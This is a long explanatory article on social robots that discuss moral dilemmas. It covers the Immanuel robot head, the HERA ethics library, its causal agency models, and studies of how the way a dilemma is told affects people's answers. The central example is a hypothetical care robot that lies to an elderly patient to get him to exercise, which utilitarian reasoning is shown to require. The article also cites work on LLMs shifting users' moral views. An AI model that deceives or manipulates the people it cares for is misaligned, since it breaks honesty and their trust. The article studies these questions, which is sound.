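# Conversational robots that discuss moral dilemmas from several ethical frameworks

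## What these robots are and which ethical theories they use

Social robots interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. A few research groups have built social robots, and dialogue programs to run on them, that talk with people about moral dilemmas. A moral dilemma is a choice in which every option breaks a duty or causes significant harm. Some of these systems can argue from more than one ethical framework, or family of moral theories, such as utilitarianism or deontology. The best documented of them is Immanuel, a robot head at the University of Freiburg in Germany.

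*An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) includes the script of a conversation between a person and the robot head Immanuel. Immanuel describes a colleague, a care robot called Jonas, which is supposed to get Mr. Smith, an elderly man with a weak heart, to exercise and eat healthier food. Mr. Smith refuses. Jonas could lie to him by saying that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. If Mr. Smith believes this, he will do his daily exercises. Immanuel asks, "What do you think my colleague should do?" After the person answers, Immanuel reveals what Jonas did, asks whether that was morally wrong, and asks for an explanation. Of the 30 students who participated, 16 wanted Jonas to lie and 14 did not. In an earlier conversation about such a lie, which Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) describe in *Discussions About Lying With An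 Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Immanuel also disagreed with the person before asking for reasons.

### Three jobs for a moral conversation

Sometimes the robot has to explain a choice of its own. If Jonas has lied and Mr. Smith's daughter wants to know why, a useful answer gives the consideration that actually determined the choice in the software. Not every robot that follows ethical rules can give such an answer. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot that simulates the results of its possible next actions and picks among them with hard-coded rules for minimising harm. This robot, which the article calls an "ethical zombie", cannot justify a choice afterwards.

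When a robot gives advice, the person asking is the one who has to act. For example, a nurse might ask the robot whether she may tell Mr. Smith a similar story. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel expect a morally competent robot to also be able to recommend an option and explain what justifies it. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compares two hypotheses about whose norms the advice should follow. The first is that people think better of a robot that recommends what they would expect the robot itself to do. The second is that they prefer a robot that recommends what they would expect of the person asking. These robots would give different advice when people hold robots and humans to different standards. If most people condemned the junkyard story from a robot but forgave it from a nurse, a robot that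 followed the norms for robots would advise the nurse against telling it, while one that followed the norms for nurses would not.

The third job is to help a person reflect, and for this the robot need not give a verdict. It can ask for reasons or defend the side the person rejected, and leave the decision to them. Lindner and colleagues, who made Immanuel, have the most direct support for this use. They report that their experiments suggest some people can use the robot to become aware of their own moral standpoints.

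A dialogue that serves one of these purposes well can still be unsuited to another. For example, a robot that argues against whatever a person believes may help that person reflect, but it would be a poor adviser, and its arguments would not explain its own actions.

### What each theory makes of the lie

Utilitarianism holds that the right option is the one with the best total consequences. A utilitarian therefore compares what happens to Mr. Smith, and to everyone else, if Jonas lies and if it does not. The lie would give Mr. Smith a healthier heart but also a false belief about a junkyard. Utilitarians disagree about how much the false belief matters. The classic version counts only pleasure and pain, so a falsehood that never hurts anyone is not bad. Other theorists, as *Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, treat false belief as bad in itself, so a lie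 always needs a good reason. Lindner and colleagues build their example the second way, and lying is still the right option because they rate the gain in health far above the harm of the false belief. If only the best option is permissible, it is wrong for Jonas not to lie.

Not every utilitarian has to accept that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* distinguishes those who judge the effects of a single act from those who judge the effects of a type of act. The second group would consider what happens if care robots lie to their patients whenever a lie would help, not just the effects of lying to Mr. Smith. Patients who learned of this might stop believing anything a care robot told them about their health.

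For a deontologist, some choices are wrong however good their results. *Deontological Ethics* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes familiar versions in which a person may not commit a forbidden act even to prevent others from committing several acts of exactly the same kind. So a deontologist asks whether lying to Mr. Smith breaks a duty, and if the duty is "do not lie", the effect on his heart is irrelevant. Before a robot can reason this way, someone has to write down its duties, which is most of the moral work. Wächter and Lindner point out that a code containing "care for the health of people" could favour the lie, while the code they consider more familiar to themselves and their participants rules it out.

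The principle of double effect is narrower than either framework. It allows harm as a side effect of a good act, if the good is in proportion to the harm, but not as a means. *Doctrine of Double Effect* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the principle in a discussion of killing in self-defence, and gives a standard pair of cases. One bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die, and another kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The principle can permit the first raid but forbids the second, even if the same number die.

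In its traditional form the principle sets four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The agent does not will the harm.
3. The harm is not what produces the good.
4. The good is large enough to compensate for the harm.

Jonas's lie can pass three of these conditions: one may treat speaking as neutral, Jonas doesn't want Mr. Smith to be mistaken, and the benefit is large. It fails the third condition because the plan relies on a false belief to get Mr. Smith to exercise. For someone who thinks lying is bad in itself, the lie already fails the first condition.

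Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, although the harm is plainly the means. A defender of the lie could argue that Mr. Smith resembles the surgeon's patient in that he both bears the harm and gets the benefit. The natural reply is that the patient can know about the operation and agree to it, whereas the junkyard story works only while Mr. Smith does not know what Jonas is doing.

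The Pareto principle is much less demanding. It rules out an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lying would leave Mr. Smith healthier but deceived, so neither lying nor honesty beats the other on every count, and both are permissible. This gives Jonas almost no guidance, because the principle doesn't weigh one good against another. But the robot can use it to detect that the choice involves a real trade-off.

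Other projects use more ethical theories. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults about two scenarios, sorting pills with an older adult and playing a game with a child. They also asked ethics experts to apply utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics to the same scenarios. Where the older adult and the child both performed badly, the experts reached cautious conclusions about deception in the riskier pill task under most of the four frameworks, and the ordinary adults were cautious too.

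### Immanuel and its several principles

Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and their colleagues, working in Freiburg and at the Technical University of Denmark, developed Immanuel as the robot for a software project called HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). The robot's name is Kant's first name and stands for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes".

Immanuel's hardware is the head of InMoov, an open-source robot that anyone with a 3D printer can make. The head and eyes move up, down, left and right, and the jaw opens and closes, so Immanuel can nod, shake its head and direct its gaze. A text-to-speech program, Mary-TTS, produces the voice and outputs the timing of each speech sound, which the software uses to move the jaw in step with the words. Immanuel has no arms or legs, and Wächter and Lindner thought that a bare head describing its own past deeds would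 sound implausible, so in the conversation about Jonas it talks about colleagues instead.

The head uses the HERA library to judge moral dilemmas. A programmer gives the library a formal description of a dilemma and an ethical principle, meaning one exact test that sorts options into permissible and impermissible. The library applies the test and records which of its conditions the option meets and which it breaks. Immanuel then expresses the result in speech, using stored sentence patterns and movements. When discussing the lie, for instance, it can cite the principle of double effect and tell the listener not to lie because that would "utilize a bad means". Lindner and colleagues list four principles in the library: utilitarianism, double effect, the Pareto principle and a rule against doing harm. The library can also run without the head. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics*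 teaching material describes it as a tool for software bots as well as robots, and directs students to a public copy on GitHub.

Why give one robot several principles that contradict each other? Its makers offer three reasons.

The first is that a plan that passes several tests might be acceptable to more people. They are right to say only "might". In one of their examples, the crew of a sinking boat can save three passengers by throwing overboard the heaviest person, who would drown anyway if the boat sank. Utilitarianism, double effect and the Pareto principle, as HERA encodes them, all permit this, but it would take a survey to find out whether most people would.

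Their second reason seems the strongest for a conversational robot. When the principles disagree, the robot has grounds to hesitate, voice uncertainty and ask a human what is right. They disagree about the lie, which the utilitarian principle requires and double effect forbids, while the Pareto principle allows either choice. Lindner and colleagues also cite preliminary results from a psychological study by Kuhnert and others, in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. If that result holds up, a robot could use disagreement between these two principles to identify questions that a human listener is likely to find hard.

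The third reason for having several principles is to give robots different personalities. A designer can give one robot a utilitarian outlook and another a stricter one, and study how people respond to each. This is useful to a laboratory, but less clearly so to Mr. Smith's household, where somebody would still have to choose the robot's personality.

### The person behind the robot

HERA can compute verdicts, but it did not compute any in the conversation about Jonas. Wächter and Lindner ran that study as a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe acts by itself. The experimenter sat behind the participant, out of sight but with a view of the whole room, and started pre-recorded utterances and movements from a control panel. The introduction strengthened participants' belief by describing the robot's interest in learning new things and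 asking them to speak loudly and clearly so that the robot could understand them. The experimenter debriefed them afterwards.

Researchers use the method because it removes failures unrelated to their research question. If speech recognition failed on every fifth answer, for example, it would spoil a study of blame. Fixed recordings also ensure that everyone hears the same story in the same voice. With this method, researchers can learn how people react to a robot that appears independent, but not whether Immanuel could have understood the students' answers or replied to them.

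### From early machine ethics to language models

The term "machine ethics" dates from 1987, and in 2005 researchers held a first symposium on giving autonomous systems an ethical dimension. Much of the work that followed built a single kind of ethical theory into each machine. In their survey, Wächter and Lindner classify Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a component that constrains what a robot may do, as deontological, along with programs that check a robot's plans against an ethical code. They classify robots that simulate the consequences of their actions and score the outcomes as utilitarian. These machines were designed to act ethically, with little or no attention to conversation. Immanuel, a robot from 2017, combined several ethical principles with the ability to defend them in speech. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner,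 2019) describes a three-year project on the related problem of how a robot can reconcile the different answers that different frameworks give.

Large language models have since enabled these robots to compose moral arguments without anyone first writing a formal model of the dilemma. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, describe these models as moving social robots from scripted roles towards near-autonomous ones. They gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 the role of a robot that must decide whom to help first, and collected 57,600 decisions. The models' choices mostly did not reflect documented differences in moral preference between the United States, Mexico, China and Japan, and prompting did not reliably correct this. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a study without robots, Lyu, Kim and colleagues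 (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one set up to argue as a deontologist and the other as a utilitarian. Participants' moral leanings shifted towards those of their model, and most of the shift remained two weeks later.

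## Choosing a dilemma and telling it to a person

Before a robot can discuss a moral dilemma, its designers have to choose a story and decide how the robot will tell it. Both choices influence people's answers and the reasons they give. Immanuel's conversations are useful for studying this because Wächter and Lindner had the robot tell four different stories in nearly the same form and published the whole script.

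### Immanuel's four stories

The lying story is the one about Jonas, Mr. Smith and the junkyard.

In the coal mine story, a robot called Thomas is checking the switches on a mine railway. Four miners are on a train without working brakes or steering, and they will die when it hits a wall. Thomas can divert the train onto a side track, but it will then kill one miner working there.

Simon, a shopping robot, is supposed to put an elderly woman's change into a donation box for an orphanage. It pays 30 euros for a purchase of 27, but the cashier thinks it has paid 40 and hands back 13. Simon can return the extra 10 euros or donate them, and it knows that the cashier has to cover any loss personally.

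Maximilian looks after the ten-year-old child of a single parent. The child wants to watch a film rated for ages twelve and over. All the other children have seen it, but the parent has explicitly forbidden it. Maximilian can allow the film or refuse.

| Story | People affected | Choice | Closeness | Life at stake | What the 30 participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | The same man either way | Act or refrain | Robot lives with him | No, but his health is | 16 lie, 14 don't lie |
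| Coal mine | One against four | Act or refrain | Strangers, all present | Yes | 24 divert, 6 don't divert |
| Shopping change | One cashier against an unknown number of children | Two different acts | Cashier present and familiar, children absent and unknown | No | 27 return, 3 donate |
| Forbidden film | One child against one parent | Two different acts | Both familiar, parent absent | No | 28 refuse, 2 allow |

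Wächter and Lindner did not vary these features one at a time, and they warn that this limits any comparison between the stories. For example, almost everyone wanted Simon to return the money and Maximilian to refuse the film. Both stories set one act against another, and both contain a familiar social rule, such as giving back money that isn't yours. Either feature could explain the agreement, and four stories are too few to tell which one does.

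Whether a choice seems like acting or refraining also depends on how the robot tells the story. Wächter and Lindner count the shopping story as a choice between two acts, returning the money and donating it. But Immanuel describes it as a decision about whether to clear up the misunderstanding, so a listener could easily think of the donation as a failure to speak up.

### The five-part script

Every story has the same five parts. In the coal mine story they are:

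1. The setting: Thomas works in a mine and is checking the system that controls the trains.
2. The problem: it notices four miners on a train that nobody can stop or steer.
3. The options and their consequences: four miners die if the train continues, and one dies if Thomas diverts it.
4. The act in question: Thomas had to decide whether or not to switch the train onto the side track.
5. The decision: Thomas did, or did not, switch it.

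The fourth part reduces the story to one act that a listener can approve or reject. Immanuel stops there to ask for the person's view before going on to the decision and the follow-up questions. The person then fills in a short questionnaire, which includes two multiple-choice questions to check that they understood the story, and says "Continue" to hear the next story. Each participant heard all four stories in random order. The colleague had performed the act in question in only two of them.

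Immanuel is only a head, so talking about colleagues suited it and also let it tell stories from four different jobs. To help participants picture the colleagues, the experimenter said that they were the same model as Immanuel, but with arms and legs. It is probably also easier to tell a robot that its colleague did something wrong than that it did something wrong itself, which may be another advantage that Wächter and Lindner don't discuss. But participants were judging robots that weren't there, so their answers may not predict how people would judge Immanuel for the same act.

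Each person gave their view before learning the robot's decision because Wächter and Lindner wanted to know whether people blame a robot more when it acts against their wishes. People did blame it more in the shopping and film stories, but not in the other two.

Asking first also records a view that the robot has not yet influenced. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies in which moral advice from an AI influenced people about as much as advice from a human. A listener could take Immanuel's report of what a colleague did as a hint about the right answer, even though it is not advice. The person's view can still be influenced after they give it. In Wolff's fourth study, participants made a decision, received advice and decided again, and they were much less likely to keep their first choice when the advice opposed it.

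### Trolley problems and everyday problems

The coal mine story is a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Wächter and Lindner adapted the story from an online study by Bertram Malle and colleagues so that they could compare the results. A main attraction of trolley-type cases is that many researchers have used them, so new results can be compared with earlier ones.

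The other attraction is that the numbers are clear. Four deaths are worse than one, so anyone who counts only deaths knows what Thomas should do. The shopping story is much less clear. Wächter and Lindner point out that a utilitarian could be indifferent, since 10 euros is the same amount whoever has it, or could favour the donation because there are more children than cashiers. They choose the second reading.

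Everyday stories are more realistic, and in Wächter and Lindner's study they also produced a wider range of reasons. The researchers counted 16 different arguments about the coal mine, 22 about the lie, 26 about the film and 32 about the supermarket shopping. By far the most common argument about the mine concerned how many people would die. About the shopping, people said that the cashier would suffer, that everybody makes mistakes, and that the orphanage would still get its three euros. The shopping story therefore gives a robot meant to help someone reflect much more to respond to.

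But an everyday story can be too easy. Only two of the 30 participants wanted Maximilian to allow the film, and nobody argued that it would make the child happy. A robot that argued for allowing the film would be defending a view that few of its listeners took seriously. The lying story seems better for a discussion because it is realistic and people disagree about it.

LaCroix (2022) makes a more basic objection to trolley problems in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, arguing that it is a mistake to use them to check whether a machine makes good ethical decisions. In a summary of the paper, LaCroix writes that thought experiments are meant to draw out human intuitions. The objection applies to anyone who concludes that a robot is moral because it diverts the train, but not to Immanuel's use of the coal mine story, which the robot tells to find out what people think.

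Drawing conclusions about the listener is also risky. Conway argues in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* (Conway and Kahane) that dilemmas do not reveal whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists, although they can help researchers study how people reach moral judgments. In the coal mine story, 24 of Immanuel's listeners chose the option that Wächter and Lindner label utilitarian, but only three did so in the supermarket story. At least 21 people therefore looked like utilitarians in one story and not in the other, so a robot that classified its listener after one story would often be wrong.

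### What makes a dilemma hard

Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* that how difficult a dilemma seems depends on who gets hurt under each option. If they are right, a designer who wants a difficult dilemma could choose one on that basis, rather than by the number of deaths or how shocking the details are.

Kuhnert and colleagues compared three stories: the trolley problem, one in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets, and the story of the sinking boat. In the first two, either choice leads to the death of somebody who would have lived under the other. In the boat story, the person whom the crew throws overboard would have drowned anyway. The researchers therefore predicted that people would find the first two stories equally hard and the boat story easier.

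They recruited 60 people online and showed each of them all three possible pairs of stories. For each pair, the participants chose the story in which the decision was harder:

| Pair | Number who found each story harder |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 pregnancy, 30 trolley |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 pregnancy, 22 boat |
| Trolley and boat | 44 trolley, 16 boat |

The two differences involving the boat were statistically significant. Participants also used a slider to rate the difficulty of the story they had picked. People who picked the boat rated it about as difficult as others rated theirs, with no significant difference.

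The choices fit the prediction, but this is limited evidence for a general rule. Kuhnert and colleagues analysed a second story with the same structure as the boat, about a hijacked plane, but did not test it on participants, so something else about the boat story could explain the result. They also told participants to aim at saving lives. Someone who thinks it is wrong to throw a person overboard might find the boat very hard, but following the instruction would mean setting that objection aside. The researchers call for a replication with more people and better-balanced stories.

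Still, designers can use the idea as a quick test of whether each option gives up something that the other would preserve. All four of Immanuel's stories pass, but nearly everyone agreed about the film and shopping stories. Since a story can pass without dividing people, a designer still has to try it out on a few people first.

### When the decision is still open

Immanuel's colleagues have already acted, so its listeners can only judge them. Two other projects use dilemmas in which someone still has to decide.

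*Interaction Design Patterns for Social Robot Assistance of Moral Decisions in Healthcare* (Jaishankar, 2020, Delft University of Technology) contains a dialogue between a doctor and Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. The patient, Mrs. Vance, is 72, has advanced bowel cancer and barely responds to speech. Her son says she does not want doctors to resuscitate her. Her daughter, who has had no contact with her for three years, wants full treatment. Pepper describes the patient's condition and history, asks whether everything is clear, explains what the son and daughter want, and leaves the choice to the doctor.

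Jaishankar developed four interaction patterns, meaning reusable descriptions of how a robot should behave in a certain kind of conversation:

- In neutral confrontation, the robot accepts the doctor's decision.
- In verbal confrontation, it argues against the decision.
- Multi-modal confrontation adds gestures and coloured eyes, which turn red when the robot disagrees.
- The reflection pattern organises the robot's questions around Gibbs' Reflective Cycle, a six-stage method that starts with describing a situation and ends with planning what to do next.

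In the verbal and multi-modal scripts, the doctor first chooses treatment. Pepper replies that this may lead to a painful death and go against what the patient wanted, though there is no proof of her wishes. The doctor switches to palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of a cure. Pepper then objects that under the code of ethics, doctors should save lives, and that the daughter wants treatment. The doctor stays with palliative care. Pepper gives reasons against each choice the doctor makes, which may help the doctor think but is not a recommendation.

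Jaishankar showed each of 151 online participants one of three videos, with an actor as the doctor. On a seven-point scale, viewers gave the multi-modal robot an average of 5.5 for providing enough support with the dilemma, compared with 4.8 for the verbal robot and 4.9 for the neutral one. The multi-modal robot scored significantly higher than the verbal robot, but it did not score significantly higher than the neutral robot on any question, so the results don't show that a robot that objects is more helpful than one that doesn't.

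The comparison has other problems. In the neutral video the doctor chooses treatment and keeps to it, so the videos differ in their outcome as well as in the robot's behaviour. Someone who prefers palliative care might rate the robot in the other video higher just because the doctor there chose it. The neutral robot also asks "Are you sure about your decision doctor?", so it is not entirely neutral. The viewers were members of the public watching someone else's conversation, so their ratings cannot show whether a real doctor would think more carefully.

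In *When I Choose for You*, a study in Genoa by Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, each of 20 participants advised a research assistant on 42 dilemmas. The participant sat next to the assistant and read the dilemmas on a screen. After each one, the assistant's question "What should I do?" appeared, and the participant pressed a key to choose one of two answers. In one example, a terminally ill patient asks whether their condition is improving. Telling the truth counts as the deontological answer and lying as the utilitarian one.

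The researchers generated the dilemmas with ChatGPT, tested 50 of them on other people, and kept 42, which they sorted into seven categories. Participants gave deontological answers more often to dilemmas about personal relationships than to those about truth and compassion. The estimated odds were about 16 times as high, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to more than 200 times. Participants also took longer to answer life-and-death dilemmas, but these did not significantly change which kind of answer they chose.

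For someone designing a conversation, the more useful result is that the variance in answers was about seven times as large between dilemmas as between people. If this holds for robots, the results of a study with a single story may reflect that story more than the participants. Wiedemann and colleagues plan to replace the assistant with a robot and compare the answers.

The two keys in the Genoa experiment also limit what people can say. When Immanuel asked an open question about Jonas, five participants argued that Jonas should find another way to motivate Mr. Smith. The Genoa participants had no key for that kind of answer.

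### How the telling can bias the answer

Small details in a script can supply the reasons that people later give. Immanuel tells its listeners that Jonas would "misuse his trust" and that the cashier has to pay for the mistake. In their arguments, listeners mentioned betrayal of trust five times and the cashier having to pay six times. The variety of reasons they gave for the everyday stories may partly reflect how many reasons the script already contained, though they may have cared about trust and the cashier anyway.

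Details can also remove options. In the coal mine story, the single miner is wearing a headset because of a noisy power tool. Without this detail, a sensible listener would ask why Thomas doesn't shout a warning.

When a robot tells several stories, their order can affect people's answers. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) discuss experiments in which hearing one dilemma changed people's answers to the next, but often not when the order was reversed. They explain this by the causal structure of the dilemmas and by how people judge each one on its own. Immanuel tells its stories in random order, so the same story doesn't always come first. But four stories can be ordered in 24 ways, so 30 participants meant little more than one person per order, far too few to detect such effects.

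Some people will already know a famous dilemma and may repeat an answer they worked out or read earlier. Familiarity can also affect how they judge the robot. In an earlier study with a trolley problem, people who did not know the dilemma blamed the robot more when it sounded uncertain. Asking at the end whether the person knew the story is a simple precaution.

### A checklist, applied to the lying story

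1. Does each option cost something that the other would preserve? Yes. Lying costs Mr. Smith the truth, and honesty may cost him his health.
2. Do people disagree about it? Yes, almost evenly, so the robot can defend either side without sounding absurd.
3. Are the stakes clear? Only partly. Immanuel says that Mr. Smith will exercise and eat better if he believes the lie, but not how likely he is to believe it or how much his heart would benefit.
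4. Has the script dealt with obvious alternatives? No. Wächter and Lindner write in their introduction that the robot has already tried other ways to motivate the man, but Immanuel says only that he is "very hard to motivate". One more sentence would fix this. If the aim is to help people reflect, though, it may be better to let them look for alternatives.
5. Is the wording fair to both sides? Not quite. "Misuse his trust" is an argument against lying, and the script could leave it out or add an equally strong phrase about the danger to his heart.
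6. Is it clear what kind of deception the story involves? Yes, and this matters because people don't judge all deception alike. According to AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024), 498 people read about different kinds of robot deception, and they disapproved most of a housekeeping robot that secretly filmed a visitor. Jonas makes a false claim about what other people will do to it, so answers about Jonas may not apply to a robot that hides a camera.
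7. Might listeners know the story already? Some might, because it resembles the film *Robot & Frank*. The experimenter should ask whether they have seen it.
8. Will the robot tell other stories in the same conversation? If so, it should vary the order, with enough participants to compare those who heard about Jonas first with those who heard about it later.

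## Modelling the dilemma and judging it under several principles

For the lying story, a programmer gives HERA a formal description of what Jonas can do, what each act leads to, what he intends by it, and how good or bad the results are. Lindner and colleagues call this kind of description a causal agency model. HERA stores each ethical principle as a logical formula. An option is permissible under a principle if a program called a model checker finds that the formula is true of the model for that option.

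The approach goes back to *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016), which combined a logic of what agents can bring about with networks that show which events cause which. Bentzen wanted the choice of principle to depend on the setting, with the Pareto principle for most civilian robots, double effect for disasters and military use, and plain utilitarianism only in very remote cases. Bentzen acknowledges that precise criteria for telling these settings apart are difficult to find.

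In practice the model is a short text file. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) print an example in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that lists the actions, the consequences, the people involved and the causal links. A few lines of Python load the file, set one action to true and return True or False for the chosen principle. HERA also has a Prolog version, according to the University of Edinburgh course that teaches it. The newest Python release listed on the *ethics* page of piwheels, a Python package site, dates from October 2019.

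### The lying story as a causal agency model

A causal agency model has six parts, written M = (A, C, F, I, u, W). For the lying story they are:

| Part | What it holds | In the lying story |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | lie, refrain |
| C | Consequences | belief (Mr. Smith has a false belief), motivated, exercises, healthy |
| F | Structural equations, one per consequence | belief := lie; motivated := belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises |
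| I | Intentions, one set per action | for lie: {lie, healthy}; for refrain: {refrain} |
| u | Utilities | u(belief) = −1; u(healthy) = +5; u(¬healthy) = −5; everything else 0 |
| W | Options | Jonas lies, or Jonas refrains |

Every action and consequence is either true or false. A structural equation such as motivated := belief makes the consequence on the left true exactly when the right-hand side is true. Each option makes exactly one action true, and no consequence may depend on itself, even indirectly, so HERA can start from the chosen action and work out which consequences are true. If Jonas lies, *lie* is true, which makes *belief* true, then *motivated*, *exercises* and *healthy*. If he refrains, *lie* and all these consequences are false. The sign ¬ means "not", so u(¬healthy) is the value of Mr. Smith staying unhealthy.

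These equations are stricter than the story because, in the model, Mr. Smith always believes the lie and always gets healthy. He also can't get healthy any other way, so honesty guarantees that he stays unwell. HERA can represent uncertainty about utilities, but Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes to future work.

### What counts as a cause

Some principles depend on what an act causes, so HERA needs a test for causation. It uses the but-for test: y is a cause of φ if both are true, and φ would have been false without y. In symbols, for an option w in a model M:

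y ⇝ φ if and only if M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M[¬y], w ⊨ ¬φ

The sign ⊨ means "makes true" and ∧ means "and". M[¬y] is the model with y set to false, regardless of its equation, and all other equations unchanged.

If Jonas lies, *belief* and *healthy* are both true. If we then set *belief* to false but keep the lie, as if Mr. Smith had not believed Jonas, *motivated* becomes false, then *exercises*, then *healthy*. Mr. Smith's mistaken belief is therefore a cause of his health, written belief ⇝ healthy. By the same method, the lie is a cause of all four consequences. In HERA, all four count as "direct consequences" of the lie, even health, which comes at the end of the chain.

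Refraining has its own variable, *refrain*, but it never appears in an equation. If Jonas refrains, Mr. Smith stays unhealthy. Forcing *refrain* to be false changes nothing, because *lie* is still false, so refraining is not a cause of his poor health or of anything else. Lindner and Möllney explain in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that this is deliberate, since it lets the models distinguish causing harm from letting it happen. As a result, a programmer who thinks Jonas would be responsible for Mr. Smith's decline cannot use *refrain* to express this.

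The but-for test also has a well-known weakness. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison, the shot is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would have died without it. Lindner and Bentzen mention this case and accept the limitation, since their examples do not need a better definition.

### The utilitarian and Pareto tests

The utilitarian principle permits an option w if no available option has a higher total utility:

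u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(w′)) for every option w′

Here cons(w) is everything in C that is true or false under w, so Mr. Smith not being healthy counts as a consequence of refraining from the lie. The lie scores −1 for the false belief and +5 for health, a total of 4. Refraining scores −5, so only the lie is permissible. The model's intentions and causal links affect this verdict only through the final list of consequences.

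For the Pareto principle, HERA sorts the consequences of each option into good ones, with utility above zero, and bad ones, with utility below zero. An option w dominates another option w′ when three things hold:

- Every good consequence of w′ is also a consequence of w.
- Every bad consequence of w is also a consequence of w′.
- The options differ somewhere: w has a good consequence that w′ lacks, or w′ has a bad one that w lacks.

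An option is permissible if no other option dominates it. The lie has one good consequence, health, and one bad one, the false belief. Refraining has no good consequences and one bad one, poor health. Neither option dominates the other, because the lie brings a false belief that refraining does not, and refraining lacks the good of health. So both are permissible, and would still be if health were worth 500 instead of 5, because the principle depends only on whether each utility is positive or negative.

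### Double effect and the lie

HERA's version of the principle of double effect has five conditions. The additional one, compared with the traditional four, is that the agent must intend something good. For an action a:

| Condition | In symbols | Does the lie pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or neutral | u(a) ≥ 0 | Yes, u(lie) = 0 |
| The agent intends nothing bad | u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c | Yes |
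| The agent intends something good | u(c) > 0 for some intended c | Yes, health |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | there are no c and c′ with c ⇝ c′, u(c) < 0 and u(c′) > 0 | No, belief ⇝ healthy |
| The good effects outweigh the bad ones | the utilities of everything that a causes add up to more than 0 | Yes, −1 + 5 = 4 |

Double effect permits an act only if it meets all five conditions, so it forbids the lie. Immanuel's sentence about a "bad means" comes from the condition that the lie fails.

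One could argue that Jonas also intends the false belief, since his plan cannot work unless Mr. Smith believes the story, but the programmer chose to leave *belief* out of the set of intentions. If it were included, the lie would also break the condition against intending anything bad. The verdict would stay the same, but Immanuel could give a further reason for it.

The switch trolley case illustrates double effect's condition on means. A bystander can throw a switch, which saves five people and kills one. The equations are one_dies := throw and five_die := ¬throw. Each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1, and the bystander who throws the switch intends the five to live. The total is −1 + 5 = 4 for throwing and 1 − 5 = −4 for refraining, so the utilitarian principle permits only throwing. Under either option someone dies who would live under the other, so the Pareto principle permits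 both. In these respects the trolley case is like the lie. But if the bystander threw the switch and the one person survived, the five would still be safe. The one person's death is therefore a side effect and not a means, and double effect permits throwing the switch.

### Does double effect apply to doing nothing?

Lindner and colleagues give two different answers about whether double effect permits refraining from action. Their table of verdicts lists the principle as "not applicable", and they explain that it makes no sense to apply it to something with no direct consequences. Later in the same article, they write that refraining from the lie and refraining from throwing the switch are both permissible.

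Read literally, the five conditions give yet another answer, which is that honesty would be forbidden. Jonas intends nothing by refraining except to refrain, which fails the condition that the agent must intend something good. Refraining also causes nothing, so its effects add up to 0, but the total must be more than 0.

"Not applicable" seems the most sensible of the three answers, because people use the principle to decide whether they may accept the bad effects of an act, and refraining has no effects in these models. But a robot still has to reply when a person asks whether Jonas may tell the truth, and a programmer could use the same article to defend "that is fine", "that is wrong" or "this principle doesn't cover it".

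### Where the programmer puts the minus one

The model above counts the lie as bad because it produces a false belief. Lindner and colleagues point out that a deontologist could instead assign the −1 to the act of lying itself. Double effect still forbids the lie, but the explanation changes. The act itself is now bad, and the false belief is no longer a bad means because it no longer has a negative utility.

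Under the Pareto principle, even the verdict changes. The principle counts only consequences, and with the −1 on the act, the lie has no bad consequences. Lying then dominates refraining, so honesty becomes impermissible, even if the programmer moved the −1 because they take lying more seriously.

Where the −1 is placed also changes the verdicts of two simpler principles. Lindner and Möllney define a deontological principle, which permits an action if the action itself is not bad (u(a) ≥ 0), and a do-no-harm principle, which permits it if it causes nothing bad (for every c, if u(c) < 0, then not a ⇝ c). If the −1 is on the false belief, the deontological principle permits the lie and the do-no-harm principle forbids it. If the −1 is on the act, the verdicts are reversed.

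Lindner and Möllney's deontological principle permits a bystander to pull the trolley lever, although according to many textbooks deontology forbids it. To get the textbook answer, the programmer has to give pulling the lever a negative utility, which means treating it as killing. Lindner and Möllney conclude that a moral judgment depends on how someone models the situation as well as on the principle.

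Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) also formalizes double effect. Unlike HERA's version, it requires that the agent would rather not have to perform an act with bad effects, and that the net good exceed some positive threshold, not just zero. A causal agency model has no variable for reluctance, so it cannot distinguish a Jonas that lies as a last resort from one that lies because lying is easy.

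### Kant's rule against using people

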